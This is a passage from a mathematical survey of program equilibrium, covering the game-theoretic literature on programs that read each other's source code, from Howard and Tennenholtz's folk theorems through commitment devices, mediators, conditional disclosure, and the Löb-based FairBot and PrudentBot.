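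This advantage lasts only until somebody builds a faster machine. Suppose a program simulates its opponent for up to $N$ steps, copies the predicted move if the simulation finishes, and otherwise defects. Another program with a larger $N$ can predict this one, and there is always a larger $N$, so Howard concluded that no program is superior to all others. Two copies with the same $N$ can't finish simulating each other, so they defect unless they also include a self-recognition test.

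### No machine can respond well to every machine

Removing the time limits does not produce a perfect player. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. The coordination game gives a simple example of the reasoning. Both players get 0 unless they choose the same letter, so Player 1's correct reply is always the letter that Player 2 plays. Suppose that some program $M$ always halts and always finds this reply, whatever program Player 2 submits. A diagonal argument, which builds an opponent out of $M$ itself, leads to a contradiction:

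1. Write a program $Q$ for Player 2 that contains the text of $M$. By the recursion theorem, $Q$ can also use its own text.
2. Let $Q$ run $M$ on the text of $Q$. Since $M$ always halts, this produces a letter.
3. Let $Q$ play the other letter.
4. In the actual match, $M$ receives the text of $Q$ and outputs the same letter as in step 2. The letters differ, so $M$ has not found the correct reply.

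$Q$ plays the same letter against everybody, so one of the constant programs "always A" and "always B" would match it every time. But $M$ can't determine which letter $Q$ plays, because that letter depends on $M$'s output.

The argument assumes that $M$ must reply correctly to every possible program, including those designed to defeat it. It also assumes that $M$ always halts, that the opponent has enough computing time to run $M$, and that the correct reply depends on what the opponent does. The last assumption fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the correct reply to either move, so DefectBot always replies correctly.

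$M$ still fails if it tosses coins. $Q$ can calculate the probability that $M$ plays each letter and choose the less likely one. $M$ then matches at most half the time, while the right constant program would always match.

Anderlini showed that the impossibility remains even if all the machines are economically optimising. $Q$ might seem a foolish opponent in the earlier game, since Player 2 also gets 0 when the letters differ. In matching pennies, however, Player 1 wins if the letters match and Player 2 wins if they differ, so $Q$ does exactly what Player 2 wants.

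Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found that a program can play rationally if it faces only a suitable class of solvable games and opponents whose programs are also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible for many other collections of games and opponents, but no single algorithm works for all of them.

In these one-shot games, it is easy to write a program that responds optimally to any single deterministic opponent, but hard to write one that does so against all of them. In repeated games, even a single opponent can be a problem, because Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that a Turing machine can play some strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best response. Every finite automaton, however, has a best response that another finite automaton can play.

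The Prisoner's Dilemma has no best program either, for a simpler reason that doesn't involve computability. For any program, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates only with that exact text, so every program is the unique best choice against some opponent. Barasz and colleagues later ran into related obstacles when they looked for an optimal program among those that cooperate based on proofs.

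### The objection that the game has changed

According to Barasz and colleagues, Binmore's analysis of machines that exchange Gödel numbers rejects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. The objection to constrained maximisation applies here too, because a player who has read that the opponent will cooperate gains 1 by defecting.

A defender of CliqueBot will answer that a program that defects here would have had a different text, so the opponent would have defected too. But this answer is about which text to submit for the opponent to read, not whether to play C or D, and a game with that choice is not the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. On this view, transparency has changed the game, and defection remains the only rational choice in the original.

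Someone who defends defecting in a single round can accept all of this. Choosing a program is an ordinary move in a larger, well-defined game, and two CliqueBots are an ordinary Nash equilibrium of that game, so no new theory of rationality is needed. Repetition also changes the game, and nobody thinks that grim trigger refutes the argument for defecting in a single round.

In practice, players are in the program game only if each program can read the code that the other player will actually run.

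Accepting the objection does limit what we can conclude from CliqueBot about Rapoport's argument. Howard wrote that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a solution in his formulation, and that it closely resembles Rapoport's. But Rapoport's players know only that they are both rational and fully informed, while Howard's can read each other's algorithms. Cooperation between CliqueBots therefore gives you no reason to cooperate with an opponent who can't read your program, even a very similar one.

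### Rubinstein's machine game

Ariel Rubinstein returned to these questions in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, where he distinguished two standards of rational play. The first requires a player's action to be a best reply to the opponent's action, and the second requires the player's machine to be a best reply to the opponent's machine. Cooperation between CliqueBots meets only the second standard.

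For the first standard, Rubinstein showed that the impossibility result depends on what happens when a machine never halts. He gave each player a default action for that case. Suppose the default in the coordination game is B for both players, and Player 1's program simulates its opponent and copies the result. If the simulation halts, both players choose the same action. If it runs forever, neither program halts, so both players default to B.

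The diagonal argument fails here because $Q$ and the copying program simulate each other forever, so both play the default action, B. If Player 1's default is A and Player 2's is B, the argument works again, since two programs that run forever now play different actions. Rubinstein doubted that such results do much to justify the study of bounded rationality. He thought the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size, and the ability to compute and observe.

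For the second standard, he compared three reasons for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" is not an algorithm, and it doesn't determine what happens when both players follow it. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires each player to know how the opponent's intentions depend on the player's own action. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" avoids these problems, because a machine that recognises its own description can carry it out. Two such machines form an equilibrium of the game in which players choose machines.

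The same construction works in other two-player games. Rubinstein calls a pair of actions enforceable if each player has a punishing action that would leave the other no better off than under the agreed pair, whatever the other did. Each player submits a machine that plays the agreed action against the expected machine and the punishing action against any other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this supports mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but not one player exploiting the other. In the coordination game, it supports both ways of matching, so it doesn't help the players choose between them.

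Rubinstein's result covers only outcomes in which each player takes a definite action. Tennenholtz, who rediscovered CliqueBot in 2004, also considered programs that randomise.

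## Program equilibrium and its folk theorems, 2004 to 2023

In Tennenholtz's 2004 model, a program can output a probability for each action instead of a definite action. In his example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Each would most like to keep their own space closed while the other's is open.

Programs that randomise can divide the gains from cooperation unequally. Tennenholtz's folk theorem establishes how unequal the division can be. A game's program equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are individually rational and that the players can achieve by randomising independently.

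### The proof by construction

Suppose two players agree on a mixed strategy for each of them, and the resulting payoffs are at least as high as each player's individually rational minimum. Both then submit this program:

```
if the other player's program = my program:
    play my part of the agreement
otherwise:
    play the mixture that holds the other player to the minimum
```

The two programs have identical text, but they can still play different strategies, because the text lists a strategy for every player and each program receives its player's identity as input.

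If both players submit this program, they play the agreement. As with two CliqueBots, any other program triggers the punishment, so a deviator gets at most the minimum and the pair is a program equilibrium. No program equilibrium gives a player less than the minimum, because a player can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays the mixed strategy that guarantees it.

With $n$ players, the text contains an $n \times n$ table. Row $i$ holds player $i$'s part of the agreement and the mixed strategies the others use to punish player $i$. Each program compares the other texts with its own and punishes the first player whose text differs. Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops, so every program halts. A player who submits a program with a syntax error gets a very low payoff.

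Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row always cooperates while Column defects a quarter of the time. Their expected payoffs are:

- Row: $\tfrac34 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 0 = 1.5$
- Column: $\tfrac34 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 3 = 2.25$

Both payoffs exceed the 1 that each player can guarantee. If Row rejects the unequal terms by submitting a different program, Column's program defects with certainty and Row gets at most 1, a loss of at least 0.5. Column would lose at least 1.25 by switching programs.

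More generally, if Row cooperates with probability $p$ and Column with probability $q$, Row's payoff is $1 - p + 2q$, which is at least 1 when $p \le 2q$, and Column's is at least 1 when $q \le 2p$. So the players can sustain any pair of probabilities in which neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Of these pairs, Column does best when Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, which gives Column 2.5 and Row 1.

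In the repeated game, the same unequal agreement relied on a public random draw, which let the exploited player distinguish a permitted defection from cheating. In the program game, Row doesn't need to check Column's action, because Row's program has already checked the program that chooses that action. The punishment is also credible even if it hurts the punisher, because the program carries it out automatically.

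### Why independent randomising is not always enough

In the coordination game where Player 1 prefers to match on A and Player 2 on B, Tennenholtz's programs make their random draws separately, so they can't both follow a shared coin flip. The best equal expected payoff they can reach is 3/4 each, compared with 1.5 each with a shared coin.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example that also separates program equilibrium from correlated equilibrium. Each of two players either fights or relinquishes. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, they get nothing. Fighting is strictly dominant, so in the only correlated equilibrium both fight and get 2 each. Programs that randomise independently can get each player 3.125 on average, the highest equal payoff they can reach, if each relinquishes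 with probability 3/8. If a single fair coin instead decided which player relinquished while the other fought, they would get 5 each on average.

### Lotteries over commitment devices

Kalai and colleagues reach these payoffs by letting players randomise over the commitment devices they submit, which can be programs, lawyers or contracts. A device space consists of a set of devices for each player and a rule that determines which action each device takes against each of the other player's devices.

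To avoid circular commitments, each device responds to the opponent's device rather than to the action that device ends up taking. Suppose two shops both advertise a price of \$500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by \$50. If the promise refers to the final selling price, the shops cannot both keep it. If it refers to the competitor's advertised price, both shops sell at \$450.

The players can replace the shared coin in the coordination game with a jointly controlled lottery:

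1. Each player privately picks 0 or 1 at random, and submits a device that contains this number and the agreement.
2. If both devices contain the same agreement, they compare numbers. They both play A if the numbers match, and both play B if the numbers differ.
3. If the agreements differ, each device plays a fallback action that its player drew in advance from the punishing mixture.

Each player's expected payoff is 1.5. Player 1 would like the numbers to match, but whichever number they pick, Player 2's is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the chance of a match is still one half. Neither player can gain by choosing the number differently, and a player who changes the agreement gets at most 2/3, so the players don't need an outside mediator to toss a coin.

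The players need to keep their numbers hidden only until both have submitted their devices. Kalai and colleagues point out that cryptography could even let them submit the numbers publicly. Each player would submit a large product of either two or three primes, and the contract would depend on whether both had used the same number of primes. Each player would know their own factors, but nobody else could work them out in practice.

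For the general theorem, each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If one player picks uniformly at random, the result is uniform whatever the other picks. The agreement divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each pair of actions, with lengths equal to the desired probabilities. The players take the pair of actions whose segment contains the result. Every two-player game therefore has a single device space whose equilibria cover all individually rational payoffs that are feasible with correlated play.

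These devices are deterministic, so they can't pick the fallback action at random when they punish. If Player 1's device could read Player 2's fallback, Player 1 could expect 4/3, the same as against a constant program chosen at random. The equal split would survive, since 1.5 is more than 4/3, but Player 1 would break an agreement to match on A only one time in five, which gives Player 1 just 1.2. Kalai and colleagues therefore choose a device space in which no device can respond to the other's fallback. Tennenholtz's programs don't have this problem, because they can draw the punishing action at random while they run. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, notes that the lottery technique also works for Tennenholtz's programs if players may choose their programs at random.

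The same technique extends to more than two players and lets the punishers correlate their actions, which can make the punishment harsher. Suppose Player 3 gets 1 for guessing correctly whether Players 1 and 2 both go left, both go right, or go different ways. If Players 1 and 2 randomise independently, their best option is for each to go left with probability 2/3, and Player 3 still guesses correctly with probability 4/9. With a joint lottery, they can make the three cases equally likely and reduce that probability to 1/3.

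### What voluntary commitment adds

A folk theorem for commitment devices would be trivial if the theorist could choose any set of devices. For example, if each player's only device always cooperated, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium because nobody could do anything else. Kalai and colleagues rule this out by requiring commitment to be voluntary. For every action in the base game, each player must have a neutral device that takes that action whatever the opponent submits. The opponent's devices can detect that the player has declined to commit, but not which action the player chose.

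The second condition keeps the individually rational minimum from falling. In the coordination game, a device that could condition its move on Player 1's choice would play B against A, leaving Player 1 with 0. When the choice is private, Player 1 can randomise and get an expected payoff of at least 2/3, as in the base game.

They illustrate voluntary commitment with a divorce in which both sides face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each can also represent themselves and either cooperate or be aggressive, but the other side's lawyer can't tell in advance which they will do. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and sometimes better. This holds because each side has only these four options. If every program were allowed, a player could always submit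 one that rewards the other side for choosing something else.

### Charges for computing time

Fortnow lets players submit any program, including programs that never halt, but multiplies the payoff of a program that runs for $t$ steps by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1. A program that never produces an action gets 0. Fortnow suggests a $\delta$ of about $1 - 10^{-12}$, so a program that takes a billion steps loses about a thousandth of its payoff.

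Little changes as long as the players gain more from their computation than they lose to the time penalty. If the penalty is small enough, they can come as close as they like to any payoffs that the folk theorem allows with correlated play. Fortnow's programs can also punish more severely because they are deterministic, so a punisher can simulate the deviating program and choose the action that gives it the lowest payoff. In the coordination game, that means playing the letter the deviator did not choose, which gives the deviator 0 instead of 2/3. As a result, the players can be stuck in equilibria with payoffs below what they could guarantee in the base game.

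Discounting payoffs for computation time matters when a player's agreed payoff is no higher than the minimum that player can guarantee. In one of Fortnow's examples, Player 1 has an action that yields 1 whatever Player 2 does, and can never get more. Even a brief look at Player 2's program would lower Player 1's payoff, so Player 1 acts immediately. This rules out payoffs of 1 for Player 1 and 3 for Player 2, which the base game allows.

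Reducing payoffs as programs take longer to run can also create equilibria in games that have none. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the one with the higher number gets \$100, or they split it if they tie. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because at least one player can always do better by naming a larger number. In Fortnow's equilibrium, each player submits a program that names 1 if the opponent's program is the expected one. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program and names a number one higher. A player who deviates either loses or runs forever, so neither gains by deviating, and each gets almost \$50.

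### Mediators and coalitions

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator only gives advice. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, study mediators who can also play for anyone who asks them to. Players may still act for themselves, and everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can sustain cooperation by cooperating for both players if both delegate and defecting for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting directly.

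This rule achieves the same result as a pair of CliqueBots, but a trusted third party replaces the exchange of source code. Monderer and Tennenholtz use mediators to achieve strong equilibrium, a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Two DefectBots are not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain 1 by switching to CliqueBots together. If both players delegate to the mediator, the result is a strong equilibrium, since no outcome gives both of them more than 2.

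Agreements among three or more players are harder to protect from coalitions. Suppose three players divide some money by majority vote. Whatever they agree, somebody gets a positive share on average, and the other two can vote together to take it and split it. The mediator then controls only one vote and can't stop them. But Monderer and Tennenholtz show that mediators can achieve stable and desirable outcomes in a wide class of games. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators with different amounts of information and find a natural class of them that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against coalitions.

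### Contracts that refer to each other

In work published in 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes replaced programs with contracts written as logical formulas. As Fortnow describes their model, each player submits a formula about whole numbers, which determines the player's action from the code numbers of both players' formulas. Two contracts can therefore refer to each other, just as two programs can mention each other's text.

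Formulas can express conditions that no program can check. For example, a contract could be "cooperate if the other player's text, read as a program, eventually halts". The condition is either true or false, so the contract always specifies an action, but no general procedure can determine which one. Peters and Szentes still obtained similar folk theorems, including for more than two players. So the folk theorems hold even when players can use conditions that no computer can evaluate, although in practice players would need some way to find out what their contracts require.

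According to *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), Peters and Szentes also objected that the devices in the earlier proofs cooperate only with the exact devices in the equilibrium, and so respond badly when somebody writes a new contract.

### Private information

The theorems so far assume that everybody knows the payoffs. If players have private information, an agreement may depend on facts that only one of them knows, and that player may lie. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) lets players commit after learning their own information but not the others'. The equilibrium payoffs must then satisfy a further condition, incentive compatibility, which means that no player would gain by acting as if their information were different. Each player's payoff must also be individually rational given what that player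 already knows.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example about war to show how much incentive compatibility can reduce players' payoffs. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2 is strong or weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the two are equally likely, Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The countries then expect the following payoffs from war and from a peaceful agreement that reflects Country 2's strength.

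| | War: Country 1, Country 2 | Peace: Country 1, Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 2 is strong** | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **Country 2 is weak** | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |

Both countries prefer the peaceful agreement in either case, but it isn't incentive compatible, because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong and get 0.8. No other peaceful agreement works. A strong Country 2 must get at least 0.7, and a weak one can get the same share by pretending to be strong, so Country 1 would get at most 0.3. Country 1 expects 0.4 from war, so it prefers to fight.

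Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in its defences that Country 1 could attack. A strong Country 2 may therefore prefer war to inspection.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this problem with devices that disclose information conditionally. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if Country 1's device is committed to the peaceful agreement and to leaving the weak point alone. In general, each device reveals its player's information only to the expected devices, and plays the agreement only if every device is the expected one. If one player deviates, the others still share their information to coordinate the punishment, but keep it from the deviator. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that incentive compatibility is then unnecessary. Players who share a trusted random signal can reach every feasible payoff that is individually rational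 given their own information, including every efficient one.

These devices again recognise each other by exact identity, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that checks behaviour instead. It runs the other programs to see whether they disclose their information and keep to the agreement. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it discloses or cooperates without completing these checks, which stops the programs from running each other forever. A shared random signal makes all copies do this together. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, because a deviator can occasionally exploit the unconditional cooperation. The most anyone can gain by deviating is $u\,((1-\varepsilon)^{-2} - 1)$, where $u$ is the highest payoff in the game. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 2% of $u$.

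Letting another player read a program's source code reveals any private information the code contains. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only the information agreed for disclosure. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it.

### Fragile agreements and too many equilibria

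The constructions that make the folk theorems so general are fragile, like CliqueBot, and they require the players to agree on more details. Their programs' texts have to match in every probability of the agreement and of the punishments. Tennenholtz notes that a computer can store probabilities only to finite precision, so one programmer might write 1/3 as 0.333 and another as 0.3333. In the coordination game, their programs would then punish each other and both players would get 2/3, even though they had agreed on the same outcome. Programs that run their opponents don't need matching texts, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the known programs of this kind could not enforce every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with two players.

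The other drawback is that these theorems, like the folk theorem for repeated games, don't predict which equilibrium will occur. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking first, but fairly likely to if they can talk, even if nothing they say is binding.

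A designer could instead limit which commitments are available. Kalai and colleagues suggest device spaces that produce only efficient or fair outcomes, and Xiong (2018) proves in *Commitment Design* that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve efficiency. Requiring efficiency would rule out mutual defection, but it wouldn't determine the outcome of the coordination game, where every way of dividing the matches between A and B is efficient. Later researchers studied how players could choose among such equilibria.

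### Comparison with other equilibria

Commitment can help a player even when only one side can commit. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea that players may benefit from conditional commitments back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1956. The standard model of one-sided commitment is the leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which the leader commits to an action or a mixture of actions and the follower sees this commitment before replying. In the coordination game, the leader commits to their favourite letter and gets 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, leading doesn't help, because the follower defects whatever the leader does.

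Folk theorems need either repetition or stronger forms of commitment. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) studies how players' choices can depend on each other when neither is available, and finds that no folk theorem holds. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* shows that repetition and commitment support the same payoffs when players have no private information, but can support different payoffs when they do.

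The table compares the main kinds of equilibrium when everybody knows the payoffs. The last two columns give the highest equal payoff that both players can get.

| Equilibrium | What a player's choice can depend on | Who must be able to commit | Reachable payoffs | Prisoner's Dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Only the player's own random draw | Nobody | Those from which no player gains by changing strategy alone | 1 | 2/3 |
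| **Correlated** | Private advice from a mediator | No player, but the mediator must follow the announced distribution | All averages of Nash payoffs, and in some games others | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Leader-follower** | The follower sees the leader's commitment | The leader | Those that follow from the leader's best commitment | 1 | None: the leader gets 2 and the follower 1 |
| **Repeated game** | Past actions, and public random draws if there are any | Nobody, but the players must be patient and the game must have no known end | All feasible payoffs above the individually rational minimum, with correlation | 2 | 1.5 |
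| **Program, with one fixed program each** | The other player's program | Both players | All feasible and individually rational payoffs, without correlation | 2 | 3/4 |
| **Program or device, chosen at random** | The other player's program or device, including any number it contains | Both players | All feasible and individually rational payoffs, with correlation | 2 | 1.5 |

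## Cooperation by proof, 2010 to 2014

CliqueBot and the programs behind the folk theorems cooperate only with exact copies. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, considered fixing this by comparing the programs' behavior rather than their text, but no algorithm can always determine whether two programs behave alike. They instead let each player state a condition about the players' actions, such as "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate".

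### Looking for consistent actions

Van der Hoek and colleagues look for coherent outcomes, in which every player's action agrees with that player's condition, because a condition like this doesn't specify how to compute an action. The wording of a condition no longer matters, since "if you cooperate" and "if you don't defect" have the same coherent outcomes. A player who uses this condition also never gets 0, because that player never cooperates with a defector in a coherent outcome.

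The difficulty is that the conditions may fit several outcomes or none.

| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| (always cooperates) | Player 1 cooperates | (C, C) |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 cooperates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 defects | None |
| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | All four |

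Nigel Howard's metagames avoided this problem only by arranging the policies in levels. In repeated games, conditions can even refer to the future. Suppose Player 1 uses grim trigger, while Player 2 defects in every round if Player 1 defects in any round, past or future. Permanent cooperation is consistent with both policies, but so is an outcome in which Player 2 defects in round 1 because Player 1 will defect in round 2, and Player 1 defects in round 2 because Player 2 defected in round 1.

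Van der Hoek and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria, and they identify a condition that guarantees a single coherent outcome. But a program has to output something, and LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) object in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the approach doesn't correspond to an algorithm when there are several coherent outcomes or none.

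### Slepnev's two puzzles

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev posted two puzzles on the web forum LessWrong, under the title *AI cooperation in practice*. In the first, a program searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that the program itself returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. In the second, two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each searches for a proof that both will make the same move, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The programs may use different proof systems and length limits.

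Slepnev thought that the first program returns 1 and that the other two cooperate. He warned that he had studied the subject for only four days and that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. Some readers expected the opposite. One argued that to determine whether it returns 1, the first program must already have determined whether it returns 1, and so on until it runs out of steps and returns 0.

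A program that searches for a proof always produces an action, even when the corresponding condition has no coherent outcome. For example, the condition "I cooperate if and only if our moves match" can't be satisfied against DefectBot, because cooperating makes the moves differ and defecting makes them match. Slepnev's program, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the moves match, defects here. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, the moves would differ, and the proof system would have proved something false. With a reliable proof system, the program therefore finds no proof. The moves do match when it defects, but the program could not have proved this beforehand.

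### Statements about proofs

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, including the principle of induction. It can express statements about programs, because whole numbers can encode a program's text and every step of its computation. Numbers can encode proofs too, so PA can also express "PA proves $\varphi$", which logicians write as $\Box\varphi$. The box obeys three rules:

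- **Rule 1:** if PA proves $\varphi$, then PA proves $\Box\varphi$.
- **Rule 2:** PA proves $\Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$.
- **Rule 3:** PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$.

PA does not prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ ("if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true") for every sentence $\varphi$, even though mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only when it also proves $\varphi$, a result known as Löb's theorem.

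To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. The diagonal lemma, which lets a sentence refer to itself much as quining lets a program refer to its own code, gives a sentence $\psi$ that PA proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. In effect, $\psi$ is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". PA then proves each of the following lines.

1. $\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, from the definition of $\psi$.
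2. $\Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, from line 1 by rules 1 and 2.
3. $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$, from line 2 by rule 2.
4. $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, by rule 3.
5. $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$, from lines 3 and 4.
6. $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, from line 5 and the assumption that PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.
7. $\psi$, because line 6 is equivalent to $\psi$.
8. $\Box\psi$, from line 7 by rule 1.
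9. $\varphi$, from lines 6 and 8.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. It is, because such a sentence satisfies the theorem's assumption by definition. "This sentence is true", by contrast, could consistently be either true or false. Two players who each follow the rule "I cooperate if and only if you do" are in a similar position, since they could consistently both cooperate or both defect. If each player instead cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will, both cooperate.

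Slepnev's first program resembles Henkin's sentence. The proof he posted on his user page, under the name Cousin it, follows that of Löb's theorem and adds a length limit at each step. The program in this proof looks for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, and then 3. A reader asked whether the same argument would prove that it returns 2. It doesn't, because the argument needs the premise "if there is a proof that the program returns 2, then it returns 2", which isn't available when the program looks first for a proof that it returns 1.

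Löb's theorem implies that if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it will matter for PrudentBot. The symbol $\bot$ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent if it doesn't prove $\bot$, and the sentence $\neg\Box\bot$ expresses this. That sentence is equivalent to $\Box\bot \to \bot$, so by Löb's theorem, if PA proved it, PA would also prove $\bot$.

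### Two FairBots

Barasz and colleagues took up the idea at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. Their FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates, whereas Slepnev's program looks for a proof that the two players' moves match.

```
FairBot(opponent's source code):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return C
    otherwise:
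        return D
```

No program can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that none works, so FairBot as written isn't an ordinary program. Barasz and colleagues give it an oracle that correctly determines whether any given statement is provable. They note that a program with a large enough limit on proof length can replace the oracle.

FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does too. Its move against a copy of itself is less obvious, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. LaVictoire and colleagues credit an unpublished 2012 draft by Slepnev with the first proof that the copies cooperate. The proof also works for two FairBots written by different people in different languages. Let $A$ be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let $B$ be the statement "FairBot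 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of the following lines.

1. $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, and PA can establish this from their source code.
2. $(\Box A \wedge \Box B) \to (A \wedge B)$, by combining the two parts of line 1.
3. $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$, because a proof of "$A$ and $B$" yields a proof of each.
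4. $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $A \wedge B$, by Löb's theorem.

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Since they are also unexploitable, the pair is a program equilibrium, in which each player gets 2.

Two FairBots don't get caught in an infinite regress, because neither runs the other. If each did, FairBot 1 would have to compute FairBot 2's move, which would depend on FairBot 1's move, and so on forever. Instead, each FairBot checks finite texts one by one to see whether any is a valid proof, and one of those texts is the argument above written out in full. That proof doesn't trace the computation of either FairBot. It uses only the fact that both programs will cooperate if a proof of mutual cooperation exists.

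There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because FairBot treats the two moves differently. A proof makes it cooperate, but it defects only if no proof exists. To prove that it defects, PA would have to prove that some statement has no proof. PA can never prove this about any statement, because an inconsistent system proves everything, so such a proof would also establish that PA is consistent. (Andrew Critch later suggested a different route to self-cooperation, which replaces Löb's theorem with a result called Payor's lemma. According to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, it suggests a program that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with it on the hypothesis that it cooperates.)

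Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that PA proves, because each FairBot then finds the proof above. LaVictoire and colleagues give an extreme example in which one FairBot adds the axiom "PA is consistent" and the other adds "PA is inconsistent". The two systems contradict each other, but the programs still cooperate. However, the second FairBot can be exploited. An opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent will defect, but the second FairBot can prove that this opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0.

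Slepnev's later draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, used two properties to define a set of programs with this robustness. Each program never cooperates with a defector, and there is a short proof that it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the moves match. Any two programs in the set cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium, so the players no longer have to agree on the exact text of a program.

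### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, since it is trivial to prove that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot earns 2 by doing this but would earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that earns the extra point but still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, so their PrudentBot makes a second check.

```
PrudentBot(opponent's source code):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
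    and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against DefectBot":
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, and so fails the second check. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason that FairBot is.

PrudentBot's second check needs the stronger system, PA+1, because proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. PA+1 includes the assumption that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. Proving that PrudentBot itself defects against DefectBot requires the same assumption. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks,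 it would therefore defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

The same problem arises with a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. This FairBot is unexploitable, and the ordinary FairBot cooperates with it. But it defects against DefectBot only because PA+1 is consistent, and PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. So PrudentBot defects against it, and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues recommend using a much stronger system for PrudentBot's second check as a safe way to cooperate with more programs, though any particular system still leaves out some opponents.

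### Is it wrong to exploit CooperateBot?

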